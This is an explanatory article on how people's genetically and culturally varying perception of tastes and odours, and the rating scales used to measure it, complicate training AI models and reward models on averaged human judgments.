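# Aligning AI models to human judgments of taste and smell that differ with biology

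## Why people sense the same food or odour differently

β-Ionone is a molecule with the scent of violets. It occurs in tomatoes, oranges and Pinot noir, and manufacturers add it to products for its floral note. Not everybody gets that note. Sensitive people describe the smell as floral and others as pungent or sour, according to Plant & Food Research's *The genetics of smell* (2013), an announcement by the New Zealand institute whose scientists studied the molecule, and some people barely smell it at all. Jaeger, McRae and colleagues (2013), in *A Mendelian trait for olfactory sensitivity affects odor experience and food selection*, traced nearly all of the difference in sensitivity to a single gene. Two people can therefore sniff the same glass of wine, describe it carefully and truthfully, and contradict each other.

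Such contradictions matter for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI models on human judgments. Aligning a model means making its behaviour match what people want or judge correct, which developers usually learn by asking many people. When people disagree about an essay or a political question, more information or a longer discussion may bring them closer, but neither can replace a protein missing from someone's nose. Taste and smell are an unusually clear case of judges differing for a biological reason, which a laboratory can often detect from a saliva sample.

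### Smell

Smelling starts when inhaled molecules reach the tissue at the top of the nasal cavity and bind to olfactory receptors, proteins on the surface of the nerve cells there. Binding changes the receptor's shape and triggers a signal, which the cell sends to the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive it. Each cell carries only one type of receptor. The human genome contains nearly 900 olfactory receptor genes, but Dikeçligil and Gottfried (2023), in *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, report that about 400 of them still work.

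Those 400 types detect many thousands of odorants (molecules that people can smell) in combination. An odorant usually activates several receptor types, some strongly and some weakly, and a receptor type usually responds to several odorants. If one odorant activates receptors A, B and C, and another activates B, C and D, the whole pattern distinguishes them even though activity in B or C does not. Most everyday smells are also mixtures. About 50 odorants make up the smell of popcorn, and roughly 600 compounds make up the smell of chocolate.

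Receptors differ widely in how many odorants they respond to. Nicoli, Bößl and colleagues (2025), in *Olfactory GPCRs through the lens of structural bioinformatics*, report that OR2W1, the broadest human receptor on record, responds to 153. In cell tests, OR7D4 responded to two related steroids with a musky smell, androstenone and androstadienone, but to none of several dozen other odorants. Nicoli and colleagues also observe that odorants from food often activate only a few receptors, while floral ones activate many. If this holds up, a fault in any one receptor should affect food smells more than floral ones. The pattern is provisional because experiments have so far matched only 12 percent of human olfactory receptors to an odorant. Researchers are still identifying the rest of the code, one aroma at a time. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *How Does the Nose Recognize Walnuts?* announced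 the receptor code for walnut only in November 2026.

### Bitter taste

Taste has fewer receptors than smell and a simpler layout. A taste bud holds about 100 cells, and most of its sensing cells detect only one of five qualities: sweet, sour, salty, bitter or umami, the savoury taste of glutamate. Bitter has the most receptor types, about 25, which detect hundreds of substances with little chemical resemblance, including quinine, caffeine and magnesium sulfate. These receptors vary as much as smell receptors do in how many substances they detect. Behrens and Schaefer (2025), in *Bitter taste receptors*, count 385 known bitter compounds for TAS2R14 and three or fewer for several others.

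Most researchers now accept that the cells for each taste quality mostly have their own pathway to the brain, so anything that activates any of the 25 bitter receptors tastes bitter. A person with one faulty bitter receptor should therefore find certain substances less bitter, or not bitter at all, but should not perceive a new taste instead. In smell, a missing receptor changes the pattern of receptors that an odorant activates, so the odorant can change in character as well as in strength.

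### What a variant does to a receptor

A variant is one of the versions of a gene found in the population. People inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and the pair of variants a person carries at a given place in the genome is their genotype there.

Many gene variants swap a single amino acid, one link in the receptor's protein chain. The receptor may then respond more weakly to an odorant, more strongly, or as before. Other variants cut the protein short or garble part of it, and some people lack the gene altogether. In *Personal receptor repertoires*, Olender, Waszak and colleagues (2012) catalogued such changes in 413 olfactory receptor genes that work in at least some people, and found that two thirds of these genes also occur in a non-working form. Among 145 people whose genomes they compared in more detail, practically everyone had a different set of working genes.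 The average person carried a non-working form of about 35 of the genes, and for about 11 of them had no working copy.

The best-known example is the taste of phenylthiocarbamide (PTC), a compound that the chemist Arthur Fox had made for use in dyes. The review *Heritable differences in chemosensory ability among humans* describes how the difference was discovered. Fox accidentally tasted some PTC and found it bland, while his benchmate, after the same accident, found it very bitter. The difference comes from the receptor TAS2R38, which has two main variants, a taster form and a nontaster form, that differ at three amino acids. Behrens and Schaefer report that about 30 to 40 percent of Europeans and white Americans are nontasters, compared with 5 to 15 percent of Japanese people. A panel (a group of people who rate samples under controlled conditions) in Munich would therefore probably report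 a lower average bitterness for PTC than a panel in Osaka, even if every member of both panels rated it correctly.

In smell, one variant usually does not matter much, because several receptors respond to the same odorant. Dikeçligil and Gottfried regard a strong link between one gene and one smell as the exception, since the remaining receptors still produce a recognisable pattern. A receptor matters more when few others respond to the odorant, or when it is by far the most sensitive of them. For instance, variants of the receptor OR10G4 explained 15 percent of the differences in how strong people found guaiacol, a smoky odorant to which that receptor is highly sensitive, but none of the differences for vanillin, to which it is less sensitive. Other receptors can also make up for a loss in taste. *Differential Activation of TAS2R4 May Recover Ability to Taste Propylthiouracil* proposes that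 some people with two nontaster copies of TAS2R38 may taste this bitter relative of PTC through a different receptor, TAS2R4.

Specific anosmia is the inability to smell one odorant despite an otherwise normal sense of smell. It was considered rare until Croy, Olgun and colleagues (2016), in *Spezifische Anosmie als Prinzip olfaktorischer Wahrnehmung*, tested 1,600 people with 20 odours and estimated that nearly everyone has at least one. They also found that three months of "smell training" was very effective at reversing it. A purely genetic account does not easily explain this, since practice cannot restore a deleted gene. Perhaps the trainees learned to notice weak signals from other receptors, or had a working receptor all along. Smell also varies with culture, language, attention and hunger, both between people and in the same person from day to day, so a disagreement between two raters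 does not prove that their receptors differ.

### Detecting, sensing and liking

A rating of four out of seven can mean different things. It may mean that the person detected something. It may describe the percept, which is the strength and quality (such as smoky or floral) of the smell or taste the person senses. Or it may express a preference among several things.

In *African Gene Flow Reduces Beta-Ionone Anosmia/Hyposmia Prevalence in Admixed Malagasy Populations*, Razafindrazaka, Pereda-Loth and colleagues (2021) asked university students in Madagascar to sniff a strong solution of β-ionone. The students rated how pleasant, strong and familiar it was, and whether they would eat it, each on a seven-point scale. They then described it in their own words. A month later, most of them returned for a detection test with six rows of four vials. In each row, they had to pick out the one vial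 that contained β-ionone, at a concentration that rose tenfold from row to row. The four ratings were only loosely related, so none could have replaced the others.

The students' descriptions differed less by genotype than the contrast between floral and sour would suggest. People with the most and the least sensitive genotypes mostly used the same general terms, such as "medicine", "perfume" or "flower". Jaeger and colleagues had found clearer differences in wording, but they had put β-ionone in foods and drinks, and smelling a strong solution in a vial is different from tasting a trace of it in juice. Vocabulary may also have contributed to the difference between the studies.

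Reduced sensitivity can make an odour more or less pleasant. The least sensitive students in Madagascar found β-ionone less pleasant than the others did. Androstenone smells sweaty and unpleasant to some people and like perfume to others, and people whose variants impair the receptor OR7D4 tend to mind it less. People who perceive the same taste or smell can also differ in how much they like it. Grapefruit, chocolate and beer are bitter, and many people who taste the bitterness enjoy them. Dikeçligil and Gottfried describe how the same odorant passes for a fine cheese when its paper bag is labelled "parmigiano reggiano" but becomes unbearable when the label reads "vomit", even though the person's receptors haven't changed.

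What people perceive still affects what they like. *Smell Is Emotion* points out that someone who detects the soapy side of coriander leaf but not the herbal side is likely to dislike it. That person may have much the same taste in food as someone who loves coriander, but perceive the herb differently.

### How AI models learn from human judgments

In the simplest setup, people rate samples and a model learns to predict the ratings from a description of each sample, such as an odorant's chemical structure. The model's target, meaning the quantity it has to match, is very often a panel's average rating. In 2017, 22 teams attempted this in the DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge, a public contest to predict how molecules smell. For the contest's 19 descriptive words, Dikeçligil and Gottfried report a correlation between prediction and rating of 0.41 for the population and 0.21 for individuals,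 where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Machine learning has improved a lot since then, but part of that gap has little to do with the quality of the models, because averaging removes both people's lapses of attention and real differences between their noses.

The other common arrangement uses comparisons, since many people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a number on either. Developers show a rater two outputs, such as recipes, wine descriptions or chatbot answers, and record the choice. They use many such choices to train a reward model, an AI model that gives each output a single score. Training adjusts the scores until chosen outputs tend to rank above rejected ones. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between the two scores.

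The reward model then takes the raters' place, scoring new outputs from the main model. Further training shifts the main model towards outputs that score higher. Nobody has to taste or smell anything at this stage, which makes the method cheap, but a mistake in the scores can affect everything the main model later produces.

In its basic form, this procedure does not track who made which choice. It treats the raters as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise that more data will average away. For example, 100 people might choose between two raspberry drinks, one with added β-ionone. Perhaps 60 of them smell violets in that drink and choose it every time, while the other 40 find it sour and refuse it every time. Or perhaps all 100 are close to indifferent, and each chooses it six times out of ten. The reward model receives the same tally in both cases and learns the same modest advantage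 for the drink with β-ionone. That score fairly describes everyone in the indifferent group but no one in the divided group.

A stable average rating does not show whether individual raters perceive an odour the same way. For Andrew Dravnieks's 1985 atlas of odour profiles, which researchers still use widely, 140 people rated 159 odorants against 146 descriptions such as "burnt rubber" and "wet dog". Dikeçligil and Gottfried note that the averages came out much the same with different sets of raters. One would expect this if raters were interchangeable, but equally if every set contained roughly the same mixture of people who can and cannot smell a given odorant.

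How people disagree is sometimes more informative than their average rating. *Heritable differences in chemosensory ability among humans* describes a small test in which eight people rated the bitterness of 23 raw vegetables. The more bitter a vegetable was on average, the more its ratings varied, and some people were insensitive to even the most bitter ones. The sample is too small to prove much, and the pattern may partly arise because ratings near zero have less room to vary. But an insensitive rater will not taste the bitterness that others do, even after trying harder or rating the same vegetable ten more times.

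More data from people whose sense organs differ would give a more precise average, but it would still be unclear whose judgment the average represents and what a model should learn from their judgments.

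## Collecting ratings that can be compared between people

If one person rates the bitterness of a drink 3 out of 10 and another rates it 8, the second person may have a more responsive receptor. The first may have a cold, may have stopped paying attention, or may drink something just as bitter every morning. Or both may taste the same bitterness, but the first person reserves high numbers for extreme bitterness. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right unless the people running the panel also collected data that distinguishes between them.

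### Repeats, concentrations and separate questions

Keller, Hempstead and colleagues (2012), in *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population*, collected most of this data. They tested 391 adults whose ages and ethnic backgrounds roughly matched those of New York City, whereas many such studies use college students. Each participant rated the strength and pleasantness of 66 odours, each at a high and a low concentration, and repeated the ratings about a week later. The researchers excluded the 21 people with the weakest sense of smell, which is reasonable for a study of individual odours but questionable for building a model meant to serve the whole population.

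The second visit gives the retest reliability, which is how closely a person's ratings agree when they rate the same sample again. Keller and colleagues compared how people's ratings ranked the samples by strength. The typical correlation was 0.66 between one person's two visits and 0.36 between two different people. If people differed only because of inattention and other noise, two people would agree about as well as one person does across visits, so the gap suggests lasting differences between people. Differences in how people use the rating scale cannot explain the gap, because the comparison used only the order of the samples.

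Most of the noise seems to arise within minutes. Fifty-six of the participants rated 15 of the samples twice per visit and returned for two more visits over a year later. Ratings half an hour apart differed about as much as ratings more than a year apart. Keller and colleagues conclude that people vary from sniff to sniff, as their attention wanders or the odorant reaches them more or less clearly, and that hormones and colds matter much less. A panel can therefore repeat samples within a single session and average the ratings to remove some of the noise, as long as enough other samples come in between for people to forget their first answer.

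Testing a second concentration helps to show whether someone is insensitive to a substance altogether or only at low concentrations. Testers could instead measure the threshold, the lowest concentration a person can detect, but a proper threshold test takes about 20 minutes per substance and covers only the bottom end of the range, according to *Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation* (Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk, 2006). Thresholds also poorly predict how strong higher concentrations will seem. In *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals*, Bartoshuk (2000) sorted 254 people into ten groups by how bitter they found a strong solution of PROP, the relative of PTC that some people barely taste. The tenth group found it far more bitter than the fourth, yet both groups had the same average threshold.

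A carelessly designed threshold test can produce a threshold for someone who tastes nothing. In the usual procedure, the tester offers plain water and a sample, asks which one has a taste, and weakens the next sample after a correct choice. If a single correct choice is enough, lucky guesses can give a person a very low threshold. Requiring two or three correct choices in a row makes this less likely but lengthens a tiring test.

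Strength and liking need separate questions because people disagree about them to different degrees. In New York, the typical correlation between two people's pleasantness ratings was 0.68, nearly twice the correlation for strength. Without a separate question for liking, someone who hates bitterness may also rate it as stronger to express that dislike. For *Variation in TAS2R receptor genes explains differential bitterness of two common antibiotics*, researchers told participants not to let liking influence their strength ratings, and gave them separate scales for bitterness, sweetness, burning and three other sensations. The separate scales also keep participants from recording burning as bitterness.

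### What "very strong" hides

Repeats expose noise, but they do nothing about scale use. A person who saves high numbers for emergencies will do so every time.

In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens tried to give such numbers a firmer meaning with a method called magnitude estimation. People choose whatever numbers they like, but they must give a sensation twice as strong a number twice as large. Bartoshuk gives the example of three people who rate the sweetness of glucose and sucrose as 4 and 8, 50 and 100, and 0.3 and 0.6. All three agree that the sucrose is twice as sweet, but we can't tell from their ratings which of them tastes the most sweetness, and it could be the one who wrote 0.6.

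Words like "strong" don't solve this, because their meaning depends on what they describe and who is using them. Strong coffee is a much milder experience than strong pain. Bartoshuk and her colleagues learned from PROP how much people differ. Among those who could taste it at all, some found it moderately bitter and others almost unbearable. Bartoshuk named the second group supertasters. They also report stronger sweetness and saltiness, more burn from chilli and more creaminess from fat. The receptor gene TAS2R38 explains only part of this, and Snyder and colleagues suspect that supertasters also have unusually many fungiform papillae, the small bumps on the tongue that hold taste buds. The boundary of the group is arbitrary, but a working definition counts the bottom quarter of the population by PROP rating as nontasters and the top quarter as supertasters.

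Snyder and colleagues report that "a very strong taste" means something more intense to supertasters than to other people, as expected if supertasters experience more intense tastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it means a sensation of 20 units to a nontaster and 30 to a supertaster. Both taste three drinks and mark each on a line from "no taste" to "very strong taste".

| Drink | Nontaster's sensation | Supertaster's sensation | Nontaster's mark | Supertaster's mark |
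|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 units | 24 units | 50% of the line | 80% of the line |
| B | 12 units | 18 units | 60% of the line | 60% of the line |
| C | 16 units | 18 units | 80% of the line | 60% of the line |

The supertaster tastes every drink more strongly, but the marks understate the difference for drink A, show none for drink B, and reverse it for drink C. A model trained on these marks would learn that the nontaster is more sensitive to drink C. More data would not correct this, because both people used the scale honestly and would use it the same way again.

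A scale that stops at "very strong" can hide differences between tasters. Bartoshuk asked 97 people at a lecture to rate the bitterness of a paper soaked in PROP, both on a nine-point scale that stopped at "very strong" and on a scale that went higher. On the higher scale, more than half rated the paper above "very strong". On the nine-point scale, supertasters and some moderate tasters had both given ratings at the top. Bartoshuk also reports a panel that rated the sweetness of sugar on both kinds of scale. Sweetness ratings correlated with PROP bitterness on the higher scale (0.32) but not on the nine-point scale (0.09).

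The choice of scale can also change the practical conclusion. In *Psychophysics of sweet and fat perception in obesity*, Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2006) report that when people rate foods against experiences unrelated to food, the ratings show that obese people taste less sweetness than others do and like it more. Ordinary scales seem to show that obese people sense sweetness normally and like it no more than others do. Bartoshuk and colleagues argue that both of these results come from assuming that words such as "extremely" mean the same to everyone.

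### Rating tastes against sounds

One remedy is magnitude matching, in which people rate a taste and an unrelated sensation on the same scale. For example, Ana might rate a tone 20 and a bitter drink 40, while Ben rates both 40. If they hear the tone alike, the drink tastes twice as bitter to Ana as it does to Ben, because she rated it twice as strong as the tone and he rated the two equal.

To correct a whole panel, researchers multiply each person's taste ratings by the panel's average rating of the tone, divided by that person's own. If the panel's average is 30, Ana's factor is 30/20, or 1.5, and her rating of the drink becomes 60. Ben's factor is 30/40, or 0.75, and his becomes 30. *A Comparison of Psychophysical Dose-Response Behaviour across 16 Sweeteners* used this formula with weights in place of tones. Participants held containers in the palm of one hand and rated their heaviness.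 People who gave high heaviness ratings also tended to give high sweetness ratings, with a correlation of 0.47. The researchers attributed this to differences in how people used the scale and corrected for it.

In 1975, Bartoshuk and a student, Hall, used salt as the standard for comparison, assuming that people who taste PTC strongly taste salt like anyone else. A later check, which compared saltiness with the loudness of tones, seemed to confirm this. But PROP had been mixed in among the other samples, and its bitterness had probably made the tones seem louder to the people who tasted it, which hid the difference in saltiness. When Bartoshuk's team left PROP until last, supertasters did find salt stronger. Using salt as the standard therefore makes the differences between the groups look too small, but it is still good enough for sorting people, and researchers continue to use it for that.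 *Automated Classification of 6-n-Propylthiouracil Taster Status with Machine Learning* classified people who rated PROP below salt as nontasters and those who rated it above salt as supertasters.

The second remedy is the general labeled magnitude scale, or gLMS, which builds the comparison into the scale. It runs from "no sensation" at 0 to "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind" at 100, with "weak" at 6, "moderate" at 17, "strong" at 35 and "very strong" a little above 50. The spacing comes from experiments on the relative strength people mean by these words, and is supposed to make a mark at 50 mean twice the sensation of a mark at 25. An earlier version covered only sensations in the mouth, so its top label would have meant a stronger sensation to a supertaster than to other people. Because the gLMS covers sensations of any kind, a rater might think of the top as a migraine or a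 jet engine, and even a horribly bitter drink should fall well below that.

People need practice to use the scale this way, so the antibiotics study first had participants rate 15 remembered or imagined sensations, some unrelated to the mouth. Some laboratories combine both remedies. *Differential Activation of TAS2R4 May Recover Ability to Taste Propylthiouracil* had people use the gLMS to rate tones, as well as PROP and salt at five concentrations each. The scale is also used outside taste research. *Spacetop*, an open collection of brain scans, uses a semicircular version for ratings of unpleasant experiences and for social judgments about people in videos.

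A version of the gLMS for rating liking runs from the strongest imaginable dislike to the strongest imaginable liking. According to *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale*, it allows valid comparisons between groups only if people's most extreme likes and dislikes are unrelated to food, which may not be true of a panel of food lovers.

### Whether the comparison can be trusted

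Magnitude matching requires hearing to be unrelated to taste, so that the tone is equally loud, on average, to supertasters and nontasters. Individuals can still hear the tone differently, so the method is suited to comparing groups and can be badly inaccurate for one person. If Ben is slightly deaf and rates the tone 20 instead of 40, the formula doubles his corrected bitterness from 30 to 60. Developers who want to predict Ben's own ratings should be wary of giving a model this corrected number.

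The assumption is also hard to check. The sweetener researchers took the link between heaviness and sweetness ratings as a sign of how people use the scale, because the two sensations have nothing in common. But some people may feel most things more strongly than others do, and the correction would then remove a real difference.

Comparing groups with the gLMS requires its top label to mean the same, on average, in each group, and there are reasons to doubt that too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage* of one of Bartoshuk's talks, women who have had children have a higher "worst imaginable pain" than men. Snyder and colleagues add that people differ in how intensely they imagine things. They suggest dropping "imaginable" and asking for the strongest sensation a person has ever experienced, though people's experiences also differ.

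The two remedies rest on different assumptions but find similar gaps between nontasters and supertasters, which is the best argument for them. Researchers can also check the ratings against the number of papillae, which they can count under a magnifying glass without asking anyone for a rating. Snyder and colleagues report that people with more papillae gave higher taste ratings on the gLMS and in magnitude matching, but that this link mostly did not appear on scales with a few labelled categories.

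That check is valuable because the rest of the argument can become circular. Bartoshuk counted 16 studies of whether sugar tastes sweeter to people who taste PROP strongly. Eleven found that it does and five did not, and she attributes all five negative results to their methods, such as a scale with too low a ceiling or PROP mixed in among the other samples. She may well be right, but if researchers judge a scale sound because it shows the expected difference, and reject studies that don't show it, no result could count against the theory.

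Critics have made two objections. Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports* defends ordinary adjective scales on the grounds that every method has flaws, and quotes Bartoshuk's admission that no standard is likely to be identical for everyone. That is fair, but a scale that blurs a difference is less harmful than one that reverses it. Birnbaum (1980) questions whether people can judge ratios of sensations at all. He compared two theories on data from nine experiments and concluded that people perform the same mental operation, most likely subtraction, whether they are asked for a ratio or a difference. If so, ratings may still show that Ana tastes more bitterness than Ben, but they can't show that she tastes twice as much.

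Neither remedy could detect a person who feels everything, including tones and weights, twice as strongly as other people do, because her ratings would look like anyone else's. This does no harm when the goal is to predict ratings, but it would matter to somebody who wanted to weigh her disgust at a drink against another person's pleasure in it.

Even on the gLMS, people's ratings of the same solution can vary widely. *One of the major challenges of masking the bitter taste in medications* cites a test in which ratings of one quinine solution ranged from 8.7 to 90, with an average of about 40. Differences in how people use the scale may account for some of that range, but the average describes few of the raters well.

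### What ranks and choices leave out

Ranking avoids the problem of labels. People can put samples in order without using numbers, and the order stays the same however they stretch or squeeze a scale. Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) chose ranking for *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* because not all of the groups they studied routinely use numbers or rating scales. Their 225 participants came from nine non-Western cultures and included hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of Thailand and Malaysia, farmers in highland Ecuador and office workers in Mexico City. Each participant smelled ten odorants from felt-tip pens and lined the pens up from most to least pleasant.

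Everyone who ranks ten odours assigns the same ten ranks, so rankings can't distinguish a person who loves all ten from one who hates them all. Ratings can reveal such differences. Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions*, had 582 people in five societies rate 15 odours. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 29 among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, 37 among Malaysians and 55 among Poles. The Hadza had three answer options and the Poles five, which could exaggerate the gap but probably doesn't explain it, because the Yali of New Guinea also had three options and averaged 54. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, also found that cultures largely agreed on the order of the odours but differed in how pleasant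 they found them, this time in another set of societies.

Ranks also discard distances, so first and second place may be nearly tied or far apart. A person with a specific anosmia still has to rank the pen that smells of nothing to them. They will probably put it near the middle, and that placement will look like a mild opinion of the smell.

Pairwise choices, the usual training data for reward models, have the same faults. A ranking of ten odours is equivalent to 45 pairwise choices, and each choice counts the same whether the person finds one odour slightly nicer or gags at the other. As with the raspberry drinks, repeating a comparison can separate mild preferences from firm ones, but only if the developers record who made each choice.

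Averaging ratings brings back a milder form of the scale problem. If the answers on a five-point scale show only an order, any scores that keep that order are equally legitimate. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* gives an example where scoring the answers 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200 instead of 1 to 5 reverses which of two groups has the higher average. Such rescoring can also change which option wins a collective choice. Few people would defend those scores, however. The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi argues against a general ban on averaging such answers, because they can still support some comparisons between groups. A sensible precaution is to try several plausible scorings and distrust any conclusion that depends on one of them.

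### Splitting the variance

With suitable data, researchers can estimate how much each source of disagreement contributes. They start from the variance, a measure of how widely the ratings scatter around their average, and treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + group's difference on that item + person's difference on that item + remainder

A woman's rating of 72 for an odour might combine five parts. The overall average is 50, and most people like this odour, which adds 20. Her group likes it less than other groups do, which subtracts 5, but she likes it more than the rest of her group, which adds 10. A shallow sniff subtracts 3. If the parts vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance, and each part's share shows how much it matters in that dataset. Ratings usually need two more terms, for people and groups who score everything high or low. Separating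 the person's 10 from the shallow sniff's 3 takes repeated ratings, because in a single rating the two look like one personal difference of 7.

In the ranking study by Arshamian and colleagues, the molecule explained 41 percent of the variance, culture 6 percent and the individual 54 percent (the total is 101 because of rounding). No culture can give higher ranks overall, so the 6 percent reflects only differences in how cultures ordered the odorants.

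The low estimate of culture's share, 6 percent, is fairly reliable. Arshamian and colleagues scrambled the odorant labels differently for each culture to simulate ratings determined entirely by culture. Culture's share rose to 41 percent, so the method could have detected a large effect. They also reassigned people to cultures at random, which should remove any effect, but culture still explained 2 percent. About a third of the observed 6 percent may therefore be due to chance.

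The molecule's share depends more on the study's design. Arshamian and colleagues chose ten odorants that ranged from unpleasant to pleasant, including vanillin and the sweaty-smelling isovaleric acid. The ten varied more in pleasantness than 99.8 percent of random sets from the same collection. With ten odorants of middling pleasantness, the molecule's share would probably have been smaller and the individual's larger, even with the same people.

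The 54 percent of variance attributed to the individual includes both stable personal taste and noise, as Arshamian and colleagues acknowledge. How much of it a model could learn depends on how much would recur if people ranked the same odorants again. If 30 percent of it recurred, to take a hypothetical figure, stable taste would make up 16 percent of the total variance and noise 38 percent, so the molecule would matter more than twice as much as personal taste. If 70 percent recurred, those two shares would be swapped. Personal taste would then matter about as much as the molecule, and a model that ignored who was smelling would miss about as much as it captured. Predicting individuals' ratings therefore requires measured retest figures for odour liking.

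Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals*, asked 909 people in 16 regions, from Argentina to Japan, to rate eight odours on 12 scales, including pleasantness, "intense", "edible", "burnt" and "medicinal". For each person and scale, they calculated how far each rating was above or below the average across all participants for the same odour, then averaged these differences over the eight odours. Region explained 9.6 percent of the variance in the resulting profiles, age 1.1 percent and gender 0.3 percent.

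Drnovsek and colleagues subtracted each odour's average before calculating the 9.6 percent, whereas the 6 percent for culture in the ranking study is a share of a total that includes the molecule's effect. Without the molecule's share, culture explains 6 of the remaining 60 points, or 10 percent. The two results are then very close, although they measure different things. The other 89 percent in the 2025 study again combines stable differences and noise, because participants rated each odour only once. Averaging over eight odours also dilutes any specific anosmia, so these profiles are poorly suited to detecting the effect of a single receptor.

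Region explained 17 percent of the variance in intensity ratings but only 8 percent in pleasantness ratings. Drnovsek and colleagues suggest that where people live influences what they find intense more than what they find pleasant. They may be right, but regional habits in using the rating scale could produce at least part of the same result, because participants marked each rating on a plain line from the minimum to the maximum, with no tone or weight for comparison. Asking each person to rate the heaviness of a few weights as well would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

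### Experience, age and illness

Stable differences between people need not come from their genes. In the study by Sorokowski and colleagues, four societies rated both the familiarity and the pleasantness of odours. Across these societies, familiarity explained 37 percent of the variance in pleasantness, while the odour itself explained 19 percent and the society 7 percent. The Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon liked the smell of leather and disliked the smell of coffee, which Poles and Malaysians enjoyed. Familiarity may not always be the cause, since people may also be more likely to say they know a smell when they like it.

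Kowal and colleagues looked for an effect of experience by comparing people of different ages. If culture shapes liking over the years, adults should disagree more than children. The study of 394 people aged 3 to 81 in Tanzania, Pakistan, New Guinea and Scotland found no overall effect of age on pleasantness. This is weak evidence against learning, because the study was unlikely to detect a small effect and young children have already eaten thousands of local meals.

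Age has a much clearer effect on how well people can smell. Keller and colleagues ranked their New York participants by overall sensitivity, from 1 for the least sensitive to 391 for the most sensitive. The median rank was 231 for people under 35 and 152 for older people. Smokers had a median rank of 130, compared with 213 for non-smokers. Drnovsek and colleagues found only a small effect of age on people's profiles, but they had set an age limit of 60 to avoid age-related losses. According to Bartoshuk, taste declines less than smell with age.

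Illness or injury can make a person's ratings contradict their genotype. Head injuries, ear infections and infections of the nose and throat can all damage taste, and a supertaster who has lost some bitterness may pass for a nontaster. Damage to the nerve from the front of the tongue can instead strengthen bitterness from the back, because the front nerve normally suppresses signals from the back one. Asking people whether their taste is normal will miss some of these cases. Snyder and colleagues note that even people with extensive damage often don't notice it, because the brain assigns tastes to wherever food touches the mouth. They recommend dabbing solutions on separate parts of the tongue and palate with a cotton swab. A panel that cannot do this should at least record past ear infections, head injuries, smoking and current medicines.

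Group differences can also be partly genetic. In New York, African American participants found androstadienone, one of the musky steroids that OR7D4 detects, stronger than white participants did. Keller and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to the working variant of OR7D4, which is more common among African Americans. An analyst who knew only the participants' ethnic group would have attributed the whole difference to group membership, and could easily have mistaken it for a cultural one.

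## Tracing a difference in judgment to a receptor gene

To find out whether a receptor explains why raters disagree, researchers genotype the raters, look for variants whose carriers give different ratings, work out which of several neighbouring variants is responsible, and test the receptor in cells. Then they repeat the comparison with other people. A claim can fail at any of these steps. Li, Kamarck and colleagues (2022), in *From musk to body odor*, counted only 15 earlier cases in which a variant was associated with a difference in smell perception and the receptor also responded to the odorant in cells. Another 13 had strong genetic evidence but no support from cell tests.

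### Matching genotypes to ratings

*Heritable differences in chemosensory ability among humans* explains that smell receptor genes are hard to read because many closely resemble one another and some people have extra copies or none. Li and colleagues, for example, had no usable data for the region around the receptor gene OR1A1 in their Chinese participants, so they couldn't use that group to check an earlier report that the gene affects the smell of caproic acid. Unread variants can't appear in the results, so a study that finds no gene linked to an odour hasn't shown that genes play no part in how people perceive it.

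The comparison itself is simple. Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of a variant, and researchers fit a line through the ratings:

rating = baseline + effect × number of copies + remainder

The share of variation that the variant explains is the variance of the middle term divided by the total variance of the ratings. When a gene has several common forms, each gets its own term. For the receptor OR10G4 and the smoky odour guaiacol, researchers had ratings and DNA from 308 people in New York. Each copy of the standard form moved guaiacol up about two places in a person's ranking of the test odours by strength, and each copy of a form that did not respond in cell tests moved it down about four. Dikeçligil and Gottfried report that the gene also explained over 10 percent of the variation in how pleasant people found guaiacol.

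With enough variants, some will match the ratings by chance. In *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of human olfactory identification*, Förster, Emmert and colleagues (2025) compared about 8.5 million variants with people's ability to name odours. If they had accepted every match with less than a one in 20 probability of arising by chance, they could have expected over 400,000 false matches. Geneticists who search the whole genome therefore usually require a probability below five in 100 million, and they need a large effect or many participants to meet that threshold.

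The alternative is to test a short list of likely genes. In *Genetic Elucidation of Human Hyperosmia to Isovaleric Acid*, Menashe, Abaffy and colleagues (2007) picked 43 receptor genes that occur in both working and non-working forms and measured 377 people's thresholds for up to four odorants. That made 172 comparisons instead of millions, so a much weaker association could be statistically significant. One gene, OR11H7P, was associated with sensitivity to isovaleric acid, which smells of sweat. This method misses any relevant gene left off the list.

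Ancestry can also produce a false match. Suppose half of a panel grew up in Japan and half in Germany. Any variant that is more common in Japan will appear linked to liking fermented soybeans, even if it only affects hair. Researchers can estimate ancestry from the whole genome and adjust for it, or they can recruit genetically similar people. Li and colleagues did their main search in 1,000 Han Chinese participants, whose average genetic distance from one another was about a seventh of the average in their New York group.

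### Separating a variant from its neighbours

A match usually points to a stretch of the genome rather than a single variant. People inherit DNA in long pieces, so variants that lie close together tend to occur in the same people. Receptor genes also often sit side by side. In 2003, geneticists found that relatives with a similar ability to taste PTC usually shared the DNA near TAS2R38, but they could not tell from this whether TAS2R38 or a neighbouring bitter receptor gene was responsible.

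Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with Galaxolide, a synthetic musk that some people can't smell. Their strongest signals were two variants in the receptor gene OR4D6. Two other genes nearby encode receptors that respond to musks when tested in cells, and a third encodes OR5A1, the β-ionone receptor. The β-ionone variant lies 14,000 DNA letters from one of the Galaxolide variants, and particular versions of the two usually occur together.

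After they adjusted for the top OR4D6 variant, no other variant in the stretch passed the genome-wide threshold. They then used fine mapping, a statistical method that estimates how likely each variant is to cause the signal. It gave one OR4D6 variant a probability of 58 percent, the other 42 percent, and the β-ionone variant almost zero. These estimates assume that the responsible variant is among the candidates, so they are unreliable if it is missing.

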